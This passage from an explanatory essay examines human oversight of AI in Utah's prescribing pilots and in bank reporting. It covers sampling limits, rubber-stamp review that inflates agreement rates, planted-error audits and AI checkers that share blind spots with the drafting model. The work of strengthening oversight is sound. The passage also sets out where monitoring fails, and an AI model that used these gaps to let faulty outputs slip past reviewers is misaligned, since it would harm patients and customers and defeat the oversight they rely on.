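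This puts most of the reviewers' time where the organisation knows least about the system. Acne creams are also a sensible place to start, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. But the evidence that the app is ready comes largely from the company. It reports more than 96% agreement with doctors in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Nolla's chief medical adviser said it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

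Physicians who approve everything without looking will agree with the AI 100% of the time, which satisfies the 95% requirement. Careless review in the first stage therefore makes the system look ready for the second. A second physician helps only partly, since both see the same recommendation. It would be better for at least some physicians to choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

In another Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Originally, the system could move to its second phase after 250 renewals in total, so it could have advanced on the evidence of a few common drugs and then handled drugs it had rarely renewed. The state now requires 250 renewals for each group of medicines.

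In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that the state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it didn't show whether later phases would be safe.

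The early results are also inconclusive. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the AI and clinicians disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. But a doctor was approving every prescription, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen without that approval. The state also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

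The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. The rate at which clinicians agree with each other is a fairer standard than a fixed percentage, because two good doctors don't always agree.

### What a clean sample can prove

Utah's final stage relies on sampling. Suppose a share *p* of all outputs is faulty. The chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* is more than about 3/*n*. If a reviewer checks *n* random outputs and finds no fault, the organisation can therefore be 95% confident that

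true fault rate < 3/*n*, approximately

If a reviewer finds no faults in 300 outputs, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 1%. If the reviewer finds one, the limit rises to about 1.6%. With Nolla's first 100 patients, the limit could be no lower than 3%.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients in Boston describe their symptoms to Google's diagnostic system AMIE before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each text chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk of harm or became very distressed. No chat had to be stopped. This is encouraging, but with only 100 patients, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. The result also applies only to similar patients, since the study left out pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and clinic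 staff had already ruled out emergencies.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the checker catches every fault in the sample. If the checker catches only a fraction *d* of faults, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). If a checker who catches a third of faults, like the doctors Biro and colleagues tested, finds none in 300 outputs, this shows only that the fault rate is below 3%. People who check samples therefore need the source records and more time than ordinary reviewers.

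Even with perfect checkers, samples are bad at finding rare faults:

| True fault rate | Chance that 300 outputs include at least one fault | Clean outputs needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 30,000 |

If one message in 10,000 misses signs of a blood clot, a health system that sends 500,000 messages a year will fail 50 patients a year. Ruling out that rate by sampling would mean reading about 30,000 messages, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. The health system would do better to have someone read every message that mentions a swollen leg or sudden breathlessness, and use sampling to find more common faults.

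A sample is also evidence only about the software version that produced it. If a vendor updates its model in February, 300 clean outputs from January are weak evidence that the new version is reliable. Mills adds that a model can become less reliable even if nobody changes it, because products, fraud patterns and customers' behaviour change.

How quickly a sample reveals such a change depends on the number of outputs checked, not the percentage. Suppose an update makes 2% of Nolla's prescriptions faulty. If the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians check at least 100 and will probably see a fault. If it writes 50, they may check only five and have about a one in ten chance of seeing a fault. A small service should therefore set a minimum number as well as a percentage. It should also go back to checking every output for a while after each update. Utah's published list of events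 that bring back full review includes severe adverse events, critical failures and data breaches, but not updates.

### Showing reviewers where to look

The best evidence for helping reviewers comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 doctors with training in AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues:

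- ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to give them realistic expectations.
- An accuracy score for the particular recommendation, with a red, amber or green light. The score was the average rating from three AI models, each from a different family.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues probably help, but the benefit could be anywhere from trivial to large. For comparison, flawed advice lowered scores by about 14 points in the team's 2025 trial. The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

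A general warning can make doctors ignore good advice as well as bad. A light that marks doubtful recommendations red and the rest green avoids this problem, but it could make doctors less careful when it is green. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and doctors working without a light catch 17 of them. The light marks 40 of the wrong ones red and ten green, and doctors now catch 32 of the red ones and none of the green ones. They catch almost twice as many errors overall, but the ten patients whose wrong recommendations were marked green are worse off, because a doctor working without the light might have caught the error.

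### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure its reviewers' detection rate by adding faulty drafts to their normal work. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A bank could take a sound narrative, add a sentence saying that the customer "declined to explain" the payments, and send it to an investigator as usual. If the investigator approved the draft, software would have to stop it from reaching the authorities.

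Planting errors would help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss, which approval records don't show. Suppose investigators corrected 70 real narratives last month and caught 20 of 50 planted errors, a detection rate of 40%. If real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, there were around 175 faulty narratives (70 ÷ 0.4), and about 105 got through. With only 50 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%, so the total could be between about 130 and 250. Even this wide range is far more useful than the number of corrections alone.

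The estimate depends on how realistic the planted errors are. If the bank plants only wrong dates and amounts, it will learn little about whether investigators notice a missing explanation from the branch. Planting too many errors could also make investigators more alert than usual and inflate the detection rate. Staff may resent being tricked, particularly if the bank uses the results to punish them. The bank would learn more by using the results to decide how much time each narrative needs.

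The experiments by Biro and colleagues and the trial of accuracy cues both used invented cases with planted errors. They show that planting errors can reveal missed errors, but they don't show that doing so routinely makes live work safer.

### Making a doctor release the advice

Most review tools show a finished draft and an approve button. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested an earlier version of Google's AMIE that they had designed around the reviewer. The AI interviewed a patient by text but was not allowed to give a diagnosis or personal advice. It then wrote a clinical note and drafted a message to the patient. A doctor saw the full conversation beside the note and the message, could edit either, and decided whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up.

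Doctors accepted the AI's message, with or without edits, in 56 of 60 scenarios in which actors played the patients. Their review took about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study.

Independent doctors judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in only four scenarios and made it worse in 13. This is an example of reviewers introducing errors into work that was already good. Vedadi and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the result. The overseeing and independent doctors may have had different purposes in mind, such as billing or explaining things clearly to the patient.

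Review was still useful in other ways. Doctors consistently corrected details the AI had made up or got wrong, and often added tests or more urgent care. But they found the work demanding, partly because the AI's notes were long. Some also wanted to contact the patient directly, which the screen didn't allow. A better version would have shorter notes and let the doctor send the patient a question before deciding.

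A bank could use the layout by putting the case file beside the draft narrative and linking each sentence to the record that supports it. An investigator would then see at once that no record supports "declined to explain".

### Using a second AI as a checker

AMIE also had an AI checker, a second agent that screened each reply for personal medical advice before the patient saw it and could revise it up to three times. An evaluator found some advice in six of the 60 conversations, but none of it was clear-cut. Early-career doctors working under the same restriction gave advice in 17. The study didn't test AMIE without the checker, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to it.

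*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes checking AI outputs in several layers. Cheap models sort the cases, mid-range models look for discrepancies, and the most capable models examine doubtful or risky cases. People review only the cases that remain unresolved or could cause serious harm. The paper gives no results on whether patients would be safer.

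The extra layers are meant to reduce false alarms. Suppose a checker reads 1,000 drafts, 50 of them faulty. It flags 40 of the faulty drafts and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, or about 48. More than half of its 88 flags are false, and a reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may stop looking closely.

AI checkers are probably most useful for comparing a draft with records, such as finding a payment that doesn't appear on the bank statement. Simple rules can do some of this without a language model. AI checkers are less useful when they miss the same errors as the model that wrote the draft. This is a real risk, because developers train many models on similar text in similar ways. If a checker misses 25 of the 50 faulty drafts for this reason and catches 80% of the rest, 30 get through, compared with ten if it caught 80% of all 50.

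The trial of accuracy cues reduced this risk by using three models from different families, but even different models can't find something missing from all their evidence. If speech recognition drops the patient's "mm-hm" about taking aspirin, every checker that reads only the transcript will approve the note. An independent check needs both a different model and different evidence, such as the original recording or the patient's answer to a follow-up question.

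Mills warns that when many firms rely on similar models, one failure could spread across the financial system. The same could happen if they all buy the same checker.

### Is it fair to leave some outputs unread?

Sampling and sorting mean that some patients and customers receive outputs nobody has checked. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects to AI practising medicine on its own and doubts that it can meet the standards required of doctors. A person harmed by a mistake in an unchecked output gains little from knowing that the average error rate is low.

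The main reply is that many people already receive outputs that nobody has properly checked. Cigna's doctors signed every refusal but spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Sampling at least shows which outputs nobody has read, and reading 300 carefully can reveal a problem that glancing at 30,000 would miss.

That reply is only partly convincing, because even poor review catches some faults. In the health system example, skimming every draft still cut the share of faulty messages from 5% to 3.5%. Switching to sampling would raise it back to nearly 5%, so patients would be better off only if the health system used what it learned from the samples to bring the share below 3.5%. If reviewers had been catching 60% of faults, the share would have to fall below 2%. An organisation should therefore measure its detection rate, perhaps by planting errors, before it stops checking everything.

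Managers could also misuse the argument. A hospital that gives its doctors 20 seconds per draft will find that they catch few errors, and might conclude that review is pointless. It should first measure how many errors they catch with two minutes.

Sampling is easiest to justify when a mistake does little harm and the person affected can notice it and get help. Nolla's patients can see if a cream irritates their skin, and can speak to a doctor for free at any time. But a patient may not find out that a message missed a blood clot until it is too late, and a bank's customer never learns of a false suspicious activity report. In cases like these, someone should check the output before it takes effect, with enough time to do it properly. If the organisation can't spare that time, it should use the software for fewer tasks.
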